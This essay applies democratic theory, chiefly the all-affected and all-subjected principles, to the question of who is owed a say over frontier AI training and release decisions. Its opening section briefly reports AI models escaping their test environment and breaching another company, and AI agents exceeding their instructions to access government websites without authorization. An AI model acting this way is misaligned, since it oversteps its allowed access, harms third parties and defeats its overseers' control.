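# The all-affected principle and who is owed a say over frontier AI risk

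## Who decides on frontier AI risk today, and why that raises a question about democracy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. In late 2026 the best-known developers are two San Francisco companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta compete with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A failure in one of these systems could injure or kill people in countries that had no part in building it. Whether those people are owed a say is a question for democratic theory, the part of political philosophy about who should share in collective decisions and why.

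A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes two ways that AI could do great harm. Someone could misuse a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or the developers could lose control of the model itself. A case of the second kind has already happened, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to run the test.

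Human extinction differs from lesser catastrophes in whom it affects and in whether anyone could seek redress afterwards. An engineered disease that killed a hundred million people would hit some countries much harder than others, and the surviving governments and courts could try to punish those responsible and compensate the victims. Extinction would kill everyone in every country and prevent later generations from existing. Because nobody would be left to seek redress, any influence people have over this risk must come before the decision to take it.

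### Training, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in isolated computer environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and during external deployment, people outside the company can use it too. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Everyone involved in this process belongs to the company or its foundation.

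The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. It said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, WPXI reports. Both companies showed real restraint and gave up time in a close race, but each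 acted on its own judgment and can change course the same way. A blog post hostile to Anthropic, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, rightly notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, so nobody outside can check the delay.

Internal use gets less attention than release, though it may matter more, because a company can use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic now says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches notes that the company itself decides which work qualifies. People outside the company have a stake before release too, since the Hugging Face breach came out of a test.

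The United States government has more influence over the third decision, public release, than over the other two. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their abilities in cyberattack and defence. The order states that this part of it does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find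 the danger.

On paper, then, the companies decide, but the government also intervened that month. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic switched them off. The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026) relays an Axios report, from an unnamed source, that the Commerce Department approved the broad launch after further testing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems about right for release but does not describe training or internal use.

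Outsiders can see very little of how this system works. The testing framework is confidential, and neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner finds it unclear, for example, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The federal centre that assesses models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

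Companies made other release decisions in the same months themselves. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders can hold a company to the safety policies behind such decisions, but the company writes those policies. In September, six companies also signed a White House accord on audits and outside evaluation, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary.

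This could change quickly. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state take the power to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors. The governor-elect said he would work with the legislature on it from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Members of Congress are preparing bills. Amodei, who heads one of the companies in question, wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept pace, so he thinks companies should not hold this power alone.

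All of these arrangements, existing or proposed, leave the decision to company leaders or American officials. American voters can at least remove some of the officials. The executive order gives foreign governments and publics no part in the decision.

### How large the risk is, and whether that matters

People close to the technology disagree widely about the danger, and in the public argument of late 2026 they tend to express their views in words rather than as probabilities. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, agreed with him, CBS News reports. Amodei rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. He thinks it depends on what developers and governments do, and that good choices could make it "very small", though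 never zero. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that AI runs on, dismisses talk of extinction as "doomsday narratives", and the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks thinks that some caution is right but that the warnings are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News. The researcher Paul Christiano, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third on the current path, but he was estimating how soon such a system might arrive, not the odds of catastrophe. Several of these people, on both sides of the argument, have money or reputation at stake.

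The question of who is owed a say arises however this dispute is resolved. Suppose the chance that a given decision leads to extinction is only one in ten thousand. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths, and nearly all of the people exposed to that risk live outside the country where the decision is made. Somebody also has to choose which estimate to act on and how much danger the benefits justify, and experts have no special authority over the second choice. If Amodei is right that the risk depends on human choices, then who makes those choices matters even more.

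People can claim a say over frontier AI without asking for the work to stop, and giving them one would not necessarily slow development. Amodei expects large gains in medicine and in reducing poverty, and a person with an incurable disease in a poor country might well vote to speed up.

### Which people?

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal write that "a few people at even fewer tech companies" were choosing to pursue human-level AI. They argue that no company board can adequately represent everyone whose life the technology would transform, and that inviting the public's input does not give it control, because whoever invites the input still sets the agenda. American officials have since shown that they can hold up a release, which slightly weakens the claim that the choice belongs to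 a few people at tech companies. Lazar and Pascal propose that "We, the People" should decide, but that phrase comes from the US Constitution, and the technology they describe would affect people in every country.

Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision the demos, and the question of who belongs in it the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the everyday example of Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges, in which only city residents could vote, although people from the suburbs who regularly drove in would also have to pay. The stakes were higher with the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the UK government represented the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United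 Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have regarded either boundary as rigged. Both could sincerely believe that the people should decide, while disagreeing about who counts as the people.

A vote can't settle who gets to vote, because someone must first decide who votes in that preliminary referendum, and then who votes on that, without end. Frederick Whelan concluded in a 1983 paper, which Arrhenius quotes at length, that democracy is a method by which a group decides things, so it presupposes the group and cannot settle what he calls "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". Suppose a referendum will decide whether a company may train a model above some level of capability. A preliminary vote on whether a woman in Nairobi should have a ballot would already exclude her if only Americans took part, and include her if the whole world did.

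Whelan thought this should moderate the claims people make for democracy. Arrhenius accepts the regress but resists the conclusion by separating two senses of "democracy". One is a decision method, such as majority voting, which does need a group to work on. The other is a normative ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, which we use to judge and choose between methods. We might well be able to use such an ideal to identify the right group, even though we could not do so by voting. This seems correct, and it explains why theorists look for a principle of inclusion, though it does not guarantee that they will agree on one.

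The oldest candidate is a maxim of Roman law in the Codex of Justinian, *quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*, which means that whatever touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the modern idea back to this maxim and note that many people credit the contemporary version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1970 Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the "best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find", but he soon listed its awkward results. He asked whether three people in one city with different stakes in schools and zoning should each vote on one and not the other, and whether people who pay more tax should have more voice. He also recalled a friend in Latin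 America saying, half-seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in United States elections because American politics affects his country so profoundly. Dahl wondered whether there might be some wisdom in this.

Dahl was writing about governments, but the friend's complaint applies just as well to a company that trains a model in California if the principle covers private decisions. Most contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce think it should. Fung and Gray open with an example close to the AI case, taken from a novel by Neal Stephenson. A billionaire in Texas starts firing sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some countries and harms others. The American government is too weak or too indifferent to deal with him, and foreign states, with no democratic way to protect their interests, send spies and in one case soldiers. Fung and Gray then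 ask whether the people abroad who stood to lose would have any claim to a say if the United States were well governed and its citizens, after proper consideration, backed the scheme.

If the same change were made to frontier AI, with Congress passing every law Amodei asks for and publishing every test result, the decision-makers would then answer properly to American voters. The woman in Nairobi would still have no vote and no representative. Whether that wrongs her depends on which of two principles should determine who belongs to the demos. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to an authority's laws or coercion should have a say in them.

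## The all-affected principle: what counts as being affected

The all-affected principle gives the woman in Nairobi a claim only if a decision made in California affects her, and theorists disagree about what counts as being affected. Fung and Gray list six ways versions of the principle differ. Their case of the Texan billionaire who fires sulfur into the atmosphere helps show why each difference matters.

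Two of the six concern the decision-maker and the decision. On Dahl's version, foreigners harmed by the sulfur could claim a say over American policy towards the launches, but not over the billionaire's own plans. Broader versions cover those plans too. A version may also cover only explicit decisions, such as the order to fire, or it may include the background conditions that gave one man the money and freedom to change the climate.

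Versions of the principle also differ in the form and amount of influence they give people. A vote is the obvious form, but foreigners might have the right to speak at a hearing, or the law might only require the billionaire to study what his scheme would do to them. Everyone affected above some threshold might have equal influence, or a person's influence might grow with her stakes, meaning how much better or worse her life could go depending on which option is chosen.

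Versions of the principle also differ over which effects count. The most permissive include any possible effect on any interest, so a farmer facing drought and a holidaymaker facing a cloudier beach both count as affected. Narrower versions include only effects on especially important interests. Mark Warren, a contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, picks out self-development and self-determination.

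Finally, theorists differ in how large a role they give the principle. Some use it as a warning sign. If people suffer serious effects and have no influence, something may have gone wrong, though the problem may be a violation of their rights rather than a lack of democracy. Others use the principle to judge and design institutions, and the most ambitious think it is what justifies democracy.

Narrowing the list of interests that count makes little difference for frontier AI, because death ends self-development along with everything else. It is harder to decide whether a mere chance of death is an effect, and how to identify the people who bear that risk.

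### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argues that a consistent version of the principle includes almost everyone. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the argument and accepts this as the only coherent reading, but thinks it makes the principle unfit for its original purpose.

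Suppose a landfill must go in either the north village or the south village, and only the people whom the decision actually affects may vote on the site. The village that gets the landfill is the one that should have voted, but nobody can tell which village that is until the decision is made, and the decision depends on who votes. If only one village votes, it will presumably choose the other as the site, so the village entitled to vote will have been excluded.

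The natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the options would affect, which means both villages. Goodin thinks this is still too narrow, because someone also had to choose the options. The council could have chosen a third village, or spent the money on recycling or a school. As Lagerspetz puts it, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could equally well be spent on another, so everyone in the world has some potential interest in how it is used. Goodin concludes that everyone should be entitled to vote on "any proposal or any proposal for proposals", and that ideally we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

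He admits that this is not feasible and asks which workable arrangements, including alternatives to the vote, would come closest to it. Lagerspetz objects that by this stage the principle has nothing left to contribute. People turned to it to learn where the boundaries between decision-making groups should go. If the ideal has no boundaries but we need some in practice, we have to draw them on some other basis.

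### One decision to release a model

Suppose a company has finished training a model and must either release it or hold it back. Releasing it carries a one in ten thousand chance of human extinction. Holding it back carries no such chance but delays some medical treatments the model would have helped develop.

The landfill puzzle arose because different options affected different people. Here, everyone alive has something at stake whichever option the company takes. The same people would bear the risk whether the company's board, the US Congress, or a random sample of the world's adults made the decision. So we can identify them before the decision and avoid Goodin's circularity.

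The case for a global constituency (all the world's people treated as one body for making or influencing a decision) needs the first of Goodin's two moves, which is to compare the options with each other. Otherwise, if the company holds the model back, someone could say that nothing happened and so nobody was affected. Tännsjö makes this kind of comparison in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, where he suggests measuring a person's stake by the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. The case doesn't need Goodin's second move, which extends the comparison to everything that might have been on the agenda, because it can rest on the two options actually before the company. So a critic who finds Goodin's conclusion absurd hasn't thereby answered the case for a global constituency.

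The claim is also much narrower than Goodin's. It gives people abroad a say over releasing this model, but not over the company's subscription prices or office locations. Lagerspetz's complaint about boundaries is weaker here, since the principle separates decisions that put the whole world at risk from decisions that don't.

That separation depends on an estimate of the risk, and people dispute the estimates. If Jensen Huang is right to dismiss talk of extinction, the model's release may affect its customers and competitors but hardly anyone in Nairobi. Somebody then has to decide whose estimate determines who is included, which looks like the boundary problem again. The problem is probably less serious here, because including someone requires only that the chance of harm be large enough to take seriously. A company that reviews its models for catastrophic risk before releasing them can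 hardly claim that there is no such chance. People who disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of extinction could still agree that the risk extends to everyone.

Goodin's point about agendas also remains somewhat persuasive. A global constituency that could choose whether to release a model in March or September, but not whether to build it, would have little control over its own safety. Lazar and Pascal had the same worry about companies that invite public input.

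### Does a risk count if nothing happens?

Suppose the company releases the model, all goes well, and the woman in Nairobi lives to ninety without ever hearing of it. The release may seem not to have affected her, or to have affected her only for the better.

Theorists of the all-affected principle have generally treated risk as an effect. Lagerspetz notes that the standard examples in the literature include chemical pollution and the increased risk from nuclear reactors. People who live near a reactor have a claim to a say even if it hasn't melted down. In work on climate change that Fung and Gray describe, Melissa Lane likewise counts both harm and the risk of harm when working out whom emissions affect most.

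People can only use a say before the decision, so their entitlement to one has to depend on what anybody could know at that time. If only those whom the risk eventually harmed were entitled to a say, we could identify them only after the accident, and in the case of extinction they would all be dead by then. The landfill example has the same timing problem.

Nearly everything we do exposes someone to some chance of harm. A person who drives to the shops might kill a pedestrian, but few people think that every pedestrian in town should vote on the trip. The principle therefore seems to need a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal for AI. Lagerspetz's statement of the principle covers people whose interests are "likely" to be affected in a significant way. Read literally, that would exclude everyone from our release decision, because someone with a one in ten thousand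 chance of dying is not likely to be affected. Tännsjö's measure would include too many people if we ignore probability altogether. The difference between living and dying is enormous, so any act with the remotest chance of killing someone would give that person an enormous stake.

It seems better to multiply the size of the harm by its probability. For someone with forty years left to live, a one in ten thousand chance of death shortens life by about a day and a half on average. That is comparable to the time lost to a bad bout of flu, and a defender of the company could fairly point out that governments make many decisions that harm foreigners more. But the company is one of several, and each may release several models a year. Over ten such decisions, the same person would lose about two weeks. If the chance were one in a hundred, she would lose nearly five months from a single decision,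 and it would be hard to name a foreign decision that affected her more. The average also leaves out that many people would far more readily lose a day and a half to flu than accept a small chance that they and everyone they know will die.

### Benefits as well as harms

Lagerspetz thinks it obvious that only harms can create a right to participate. Bengtson's *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* (2021) quotes several theorists who say or imply the same, including Whelan, who saw the principle as a way for people to defend themselves against burdens that others impose. It isn't clear what people would need to defend themselves against if a decision will only benefit them.

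Bengtson disagrees. He identifies two main reasons people have given for the principle, that it gives people an opportunity to protect their interests and that it lets them govern themselves, and argues that both cover benefits as well as harms. The AI case supports him. If the delayed treatments would have saved a man with an incurable disease, holding the model back withholds a benefit from him but exposes him to no new danger. If only harms count, he has a claim to a say when the company considers releasing the model, because release carries a risk, but not when it considers holding the model back, even though these are the same decision. He could easily have more to gain from release than the day and a half he stands to lose, so a rule that gave him a say only because he might be harmed would misdescribe his interest.

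Benefits and harms can arrive together, as in an example from philanthropy that Fung and Gray take from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment in Botswana, and deaths from the disease fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked, and some people argue that the foundation's higher pay had drawn doctors and nurses away from primary care. Patients had little say in any of this. Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation should have given them influence even if it had done no harm, because it is disrespectful to decide for other adults what is good for them. An AI company that expects its models to cure diseases in poor countries is open to the same criticism if it never asks the people there which risks they would accept for a cure.

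Counting benefits as well as risks can widen the group of people owed a say in a decision, such as a government's ban on a safe and useful medical model. It adds no one when the decision already puts everyone at risk.

### People who do not yet exist

Future generations can't take part in decisions we make now, so if those decisions affect them, the all-affected principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö denies that major political decisions affect people who will live more than a few generations from now. Such decisions change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries a different policy would have led to entirely different people. Someone born into a polluted world can't complain that the policy behind it made her worse off, since without it she would never have been born. People who would never be born because of extinction aren't affected either, since they would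 never exist. Tännsjö still thinks the future matters morally, because an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. He thinks present voters should try to find the morally right answer rather than appoint representatives for the unborn, whom the unborn could never hold responsible. On this view the principle no longer demands the impossible, but it also doesn't cover what many people would consider the worst part of extinction. It does cover children already born, because they exist and face the risk too.

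### Including the wrong people

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it also suggests that nobody else should. Otherwise, as Lagerspetz points out, a million people with nothing at stake could outvote a thousand with everything at stake, and the thousand would hardly be governing themselves.

Goodin thinks that this danger is imaginary. If people vote only on their interests, the million unaffected people have no reason to prefer either side, so they will vote at random, split about evenly, and leave the thousand to decide the outcome. But a million random votes typically leave a gap of around a thousand between the two sides. Even if the thousand affected people all agreed, they would lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the side with more support among them would lose about four times in ten. Lagerspetz replies that people with nothing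 at stake would simply stay at home, which would solve the problem, but that real voters do neither. They turn out because of trivial interests, old prejudices, or opinions about how their neighbours should live. If Goodin were right, he adds, no region would ever have a reason to want autonomy from a larger country in which its people could vote.

Jennifer Rubenstein calls this the "exclusive face" of the principle. Fung and Gray report that she concludes from it that some aid organizations shouldn't exist in anything like their current form, and that local people should take over their work, because the organizations' staff and donors mostly don't live with the results of their decisions.

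The all-affected principle excludes nobody from a decision that risks extinction, because everyone is affected. A campaigner in London who speaks up about the danger to people in Kenya also has her own life at stake, which is rarely true of an aid worker. Excluding unaffected people matters more for smaller catastrophes and for the many AI decisions whose effects are local. If Kenyans were deciding whether their hospitals should use a particular model, a worldwide vote would let people who would never be treated there outvote them.

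The opposite worry is that a worldwide constituency is too big, and that the principle gives no guidance once we settle for less. Tännsjö reasonably replies to the general charge of vagueness that an ideal can settle some disputes without settling all of them. Boudou's *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* defends the principle as the right test of democratic legitimacy but denies that it should lead to a worldwide demos. Lagerspetz makes a sharper point. If all of humanity should decide but can't, it doesn't follow that the next largest group that can decide should do so, since whatever ruled out the first group may also count against the second. Tännsjö, discussing future generations, suggests that including only some of the people affected can bias the result in their favour, so it might even be better to include none of them.

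American voters can't easily stand in for everybody else, because their interests differ. Americans share the risk of extinction equally with the rest of the world, but they would receive more of the tax revenue from frontier AI, and their government would gain most of the military advantage. A vote of Congress would be more democratic for Americans than a decision by a company's board, but whether it would serve people in Kenya any better depends on what Americans wanted.

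### Why should being affected give anyone a say?

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, doubt the assumption behind everything so far, that being affected matters. They look for a reason why being affected by a decision should entitle someone to take part in it. They find three in the literature (that participation protects her interests, makes her self-governing, and promotes welfare) and argue that all three fail. They then consider two of their own, fairness and equal relations between people, and reject those as well. They conclude that we should suspend belief in the principle or look for a reason that nobody has yet found. Bengtson relied on two of the three reasons from the literature in his paper about benefits, but this is not a contradiction, since he argued there only that those reasons, if we accept them, don't distinguish benefits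 from harms.

Protection is a weak reason to give affected people a vote in a constituency of billions. One ballot has practically no chance of changing the result, so it gives a woman in Nairobi almost no protection. A competent safety regulator would do far more for her. Self-government is a weak reason too, because it is hard to see how she governs herself if the rest of the world outvotes her.

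But both doubts also apply to national elections. A single voter in California has very little chance of deciding anything, yet we don't usually conclude that Californians have no claim to vote. Votes protect people mainly as members of groups, because a politician can safely ignore one Kenyan but not fifty million. The argument from protection is also unusually strong for extinction, because nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. However, the argument supports a claim to effective influence, which needn't be an equal vote.

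Miklosi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, objects that arguments for global democracy don't properly specify what is wrong with being affected. For frontier AI, an obvious candidate is risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm by one's own actions, whether or not the harm occurs. If the danger is the only thing wrong with this, a company that made its model safe would owe nobody a vote. But part of the wrong may be that someone else decided how much danger a person should live with and what benefits would justify it, and safety measures alone won't remove that. This second account seems closer to what people mean when they object to a few companies choosing for everyone. It is also harder to derive from the mere fact of being affected, since it concerns who has power over whom.

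Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. She thinks that other people's interests bear mainly on how the decision should be made. Her first example comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If several people want to marry me, my choice affects all of them deeply, and I should be considerate towards the ones I turn down, but they don't get a say. Similarly, a university's choice of a new lecturer affects the candidates more than almost anyone, yet it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. On this view, an AI company should take the interests of people in Kenya into account but need not give them a part in the decision.

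These examples are persuasive because we already think the decision belongs to someone. I have a right to choose whom I marry, and a rejected suitor had no right to marry me. It is much less clear that a company has a right to expose strangers to a chance of death, however carefully it considers them first. Its owners and staff also stand to gain from release, so relying on them to weigh everyone else's interests requires a lot of trust. Valentini could accept most of this. She thinks who should decide depends on the values at stake in each practice, including security and respect for fundamental rights, and for frontier AI those values might well support giving outsiders a say. She would deny only that a general rule about affected people explains why outsiders should have one.

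Her other argument draws on her own experience. In 2016 Valentini was an Italian citizen living in Britain, and she could vote neither in the referendum on leaving the European Union nor in the American presidential election. She thinks the American result mattered more to her, since she could escape Brexit by moving to the continent, as she later did, but nobody could escape a Trump presidency. Yet being left out of the referendum troubled her much more. One reason she gives is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable and incompatible with the existing system of states. If nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, the United States didn't wrong her by leaving her out. She adds that Britain was changing the terms on which she had moved there.

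If that is right, the woman in Nairobi can't complain that she has no ballot on a model's release, because nobody could organize such a vote now. Her feelings may be a poor guide to whether she is owed one. People tend to resent losing what they had come to expect, so someone who never expected a vote may not resent lacking one even if she was owed it. Infeasibility also excuses a company only from what it can't do. Lagerspetz criticizes the principle but concludes that when an organization's decision significantly affects someone's life, she has at least a prima facie right to put her view to the people making it. A company could meet that demand now by publishing its plans before a release and answering objections from people abroad.

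## The all-subjected principle: legal authority and coercion

By 1989, Robert Dahl was writing about the people who are subject to a government and its laws, rather than everyone its decisions affect. Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, traces the all-subjected principle to this later work. Under this principle, even if a model might kill the woman in Nairobi, she has a claim to a say only if the people who decide about the model also have authority over her or coerce her.

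Many theorists prefer this principle because it ties the vote to the power that votes are meant to justify. A Kenyan tea grower may lose money when Americans switch to coffee, but no American has ordered her to do anything. Governments give orders and punish people who disobey, so a free person can reasonably demand a part in making the rules. The principle also helps explain why some people should not have a vote. In apartheid South Africa, only people who weren't black could vote on laws that applied only to black people. This was wrong partly because the voters were making rules they would never have to follow.

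The principle also seems to produce a smaller and more definite demos, because a country's laws mostly bind the people who live there, whereas Goodin's version of the all-affected principle includes nearly everyone. Supporters call this realistic because it is close to what democracies already do. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the principle as sympathetically as they can and conclude that even the best version has serious difficulties.

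### Being bound by a law

On the simplest account, you are subject to a law if a court could apply it to you for breaking it. How likely you are to break it doesn't matter, so someone who would never commit murder is still subject to the law against it.

Goodin and Arrhenius point out in an earlier paper, which appears in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), that most laws apply only under certain conditions. Some conditions concern jurisdiction, such as being in the United States, and others concern the content of the law. The American conscription law of 1917, for example, required men between 21 and 30 to register for the draft. If the law bound only people who met all these conditions, then only young men in the United States should have had a vote on it. But we could also say that the law gave everyone on earth a conditional duty to register if they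 were young men in the United States. On that reading, a grandmother in Lima complied with the law because she didn't meet its conditions, and she was entitled to a vote on it.

The most promising version combines the two readings. It treats jurisdiction as a strict condition, so an ordinary law binds only people in the country. It treats every other condition as part of a conditional duty, so every resident is subject to every law. Residents get a vote on all their country's laws, even if they aren't citizens, and people abroad get a vote only on laws that bind them there.

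Suppose California is considering a law that would make developers test their models for catastrophic risks. If the law binds only those who must do the testing, only AI companies should have a say over it. Goodin and Arrhenius raise the same problem about pollution, where polluters would have a vote but the people who drink the water would not. The combined version sensibly gives everyone else in California a say too, but for an odd reason. A nurse in Fresno gets her vote because she might one day start an AI company, not because a model might kill her. That is surely the wrong reason. If the right reason is the danger, it applies to the woman in Nairobi too.

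A defender could reply that the nurse should vote because she lives under California's legal system as a whole, so nobody needs to go through its laws one by one. The political philosopher David Miller has similarly suggested that people should have a vote if a significant proportion of a country's laws apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius object that laws are hard to count, since a legislature could pass the same rules as one act or as twenty. A few laws with heavy penalties might also matter more to someone than hundreds she will never encounter. But asking which laws matter most to her means asking how they affect her, which the all-subjected principle was supposed to avoid. The objection works well against counting laws, but less well against the rough idea of living under a legal system. Most people know which country's police would come to arrest them, though there are hard cases, such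 as someone who spends half of every year in South Africa.

Governments also make important decisions without passing laws, such as going to war, leaving treaties and closing borders. Goodin and Arrhenius think people should have democratic control over these decisions for the same reason they should control legislation, which is awkward for a principle about being bound by law. A government that lets a company release a dangerous model is making this kind of decision, since it can allow the release without passing any law.

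### Living under an authority

Beckman applies the all-subjected principle to systems of rules, which include not only a country's legal system but also the International Chess Federation and the local scout club. People who make decisions under these rules claim the authority to tell others how to behave, and the others are subject to the decisions as far as that claimed authority extends. He draws here on the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz. On this account, a person can be subject to a decision without facing any threat of force, as chess players are when the federation decides how they must play.

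Beckman counts corporations among the associations that claim this kind of authority. When an AI company's board decides to release a model, it gives instructions to its engineers, who might therefore have a claim to take part in the decision, but it gives none to the woman in Nairobi. It seems strange that the engineers who carry out a dangerous release should have a democratic claim over it when the strangers it endangers have none.

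Beckman would probably accept this. He thinks democracy concerns who makes the rules that people are meant to follow, not decisions that affect people, or even those that coerce or dominate them. He also says that he aims to make the principle precise rather than to justify it, and that settling who may take part in a decision doesn't settle whose interests the decision-makers should consider. So on his view a company could owe people in Kenya a great deal of care without owing them a vote, which is close to Valentini's conclusion.

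### Being coerced

On a third account, people are subject to a decision if a state coerces them in carrying it out. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses this account to argue that foreigners are owed a say over border controls. He argues that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, and that this requires giving them a real opportunity to take part, not just having officials weigh their interests for them. Since states coerce foreigners at their borders, with dogs, electric wires, prisons and guns, foreigners should have a part in deciding border policy, or at least in deciding whether a state may set the policy alone. The worldwide institutions this would require don't exist, so Abizadeh concludes that present border controls lack democratic legitimacy.

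He neither relies on the all-affected principle nor rejects it. His argument depends on what coercion does to a person's autonomy, her ability to run her own life. Following Raz, he thinks autonomy requires the right mental capacities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion always invades that independence, even if it leaves the person with many good options.

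Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replies that border controls only prevent people from doing something, which need not undermine their autonomy. As Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, Miller thinks a state stops foreigners from doing one specific thing and leaves their other options open. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter that she won't go with him to a particular Thai restaurant but will go to any other. She has ruled out one way of spending the evening but hasn't coerced him.

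Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, answers by changing the threat in the example. If Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to the Thai restaurant, she coerces him even if he has many other restaurants to choose from, and states back their laws with threats of this kind. The law against murder also forbids only one thing and leaves people many other options. If that made it mere prevention, much of the criminal law would need no democratic justification. Abizadeh also quotes Miller's own 1989 criticism of the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which Miller wrote that a threat coerces people even when they avoid the punishment by obeying.

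Abizadeh's account of what coercion is seems stronger than Miller's. But Miller could still be right that some coercion matters too little to give anyone a vote. He imagines a landowner who threatens to have people shot if they set foot on his remote Scottish island, where most of us have no wish to go. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a later reply to Abizadeh, proposes that coercion needs democratic justification only for people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. That describes a country's residents better than a tourist turned away at the airport, though it might also describe a refugee whom every safe country refuses for life.

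This dispute makes little difference for frontier AI. Abizadeh's argument applies only when a state uses force against foreigners or threatens to. A company that releases a risky model does neither to the woman in Nairobi, and neither does the government that allows the release. If Abizadeh is right, she has a claim to a say over the American border, even if she never wants to cross it, but his argument gives her no such claim over a model that could kill her at home.

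### Bureaucracia and Lazyland

The philosopher Vuko Andrić argues that the all-subjected principle gives the wrong people a vote, whether being subjected means being bound by law or being coerced. He imagines a country, Bureaucracia, with detailed traffic laws, and another, Lazyland, which has passed a law adopting whatever traffic laws Bureaucracia has. Bureaucracia then holds a vote on a highway speed limit. The limit will also bind the Lazylanders, who hate the idea, so on the legal account they should have a vote. That seems wrong, because the Bureaucracians never set out to govern anyone else and the Lazylanders could repeal their own law at any time. Andrić then adds an agreement under which Bureaucracia's police patrol Lazyland's highways and fine people for speeding. Bureaucracia now coerces the Lazylanders too, but it still seems wrong to give them a vote on its speed limit.

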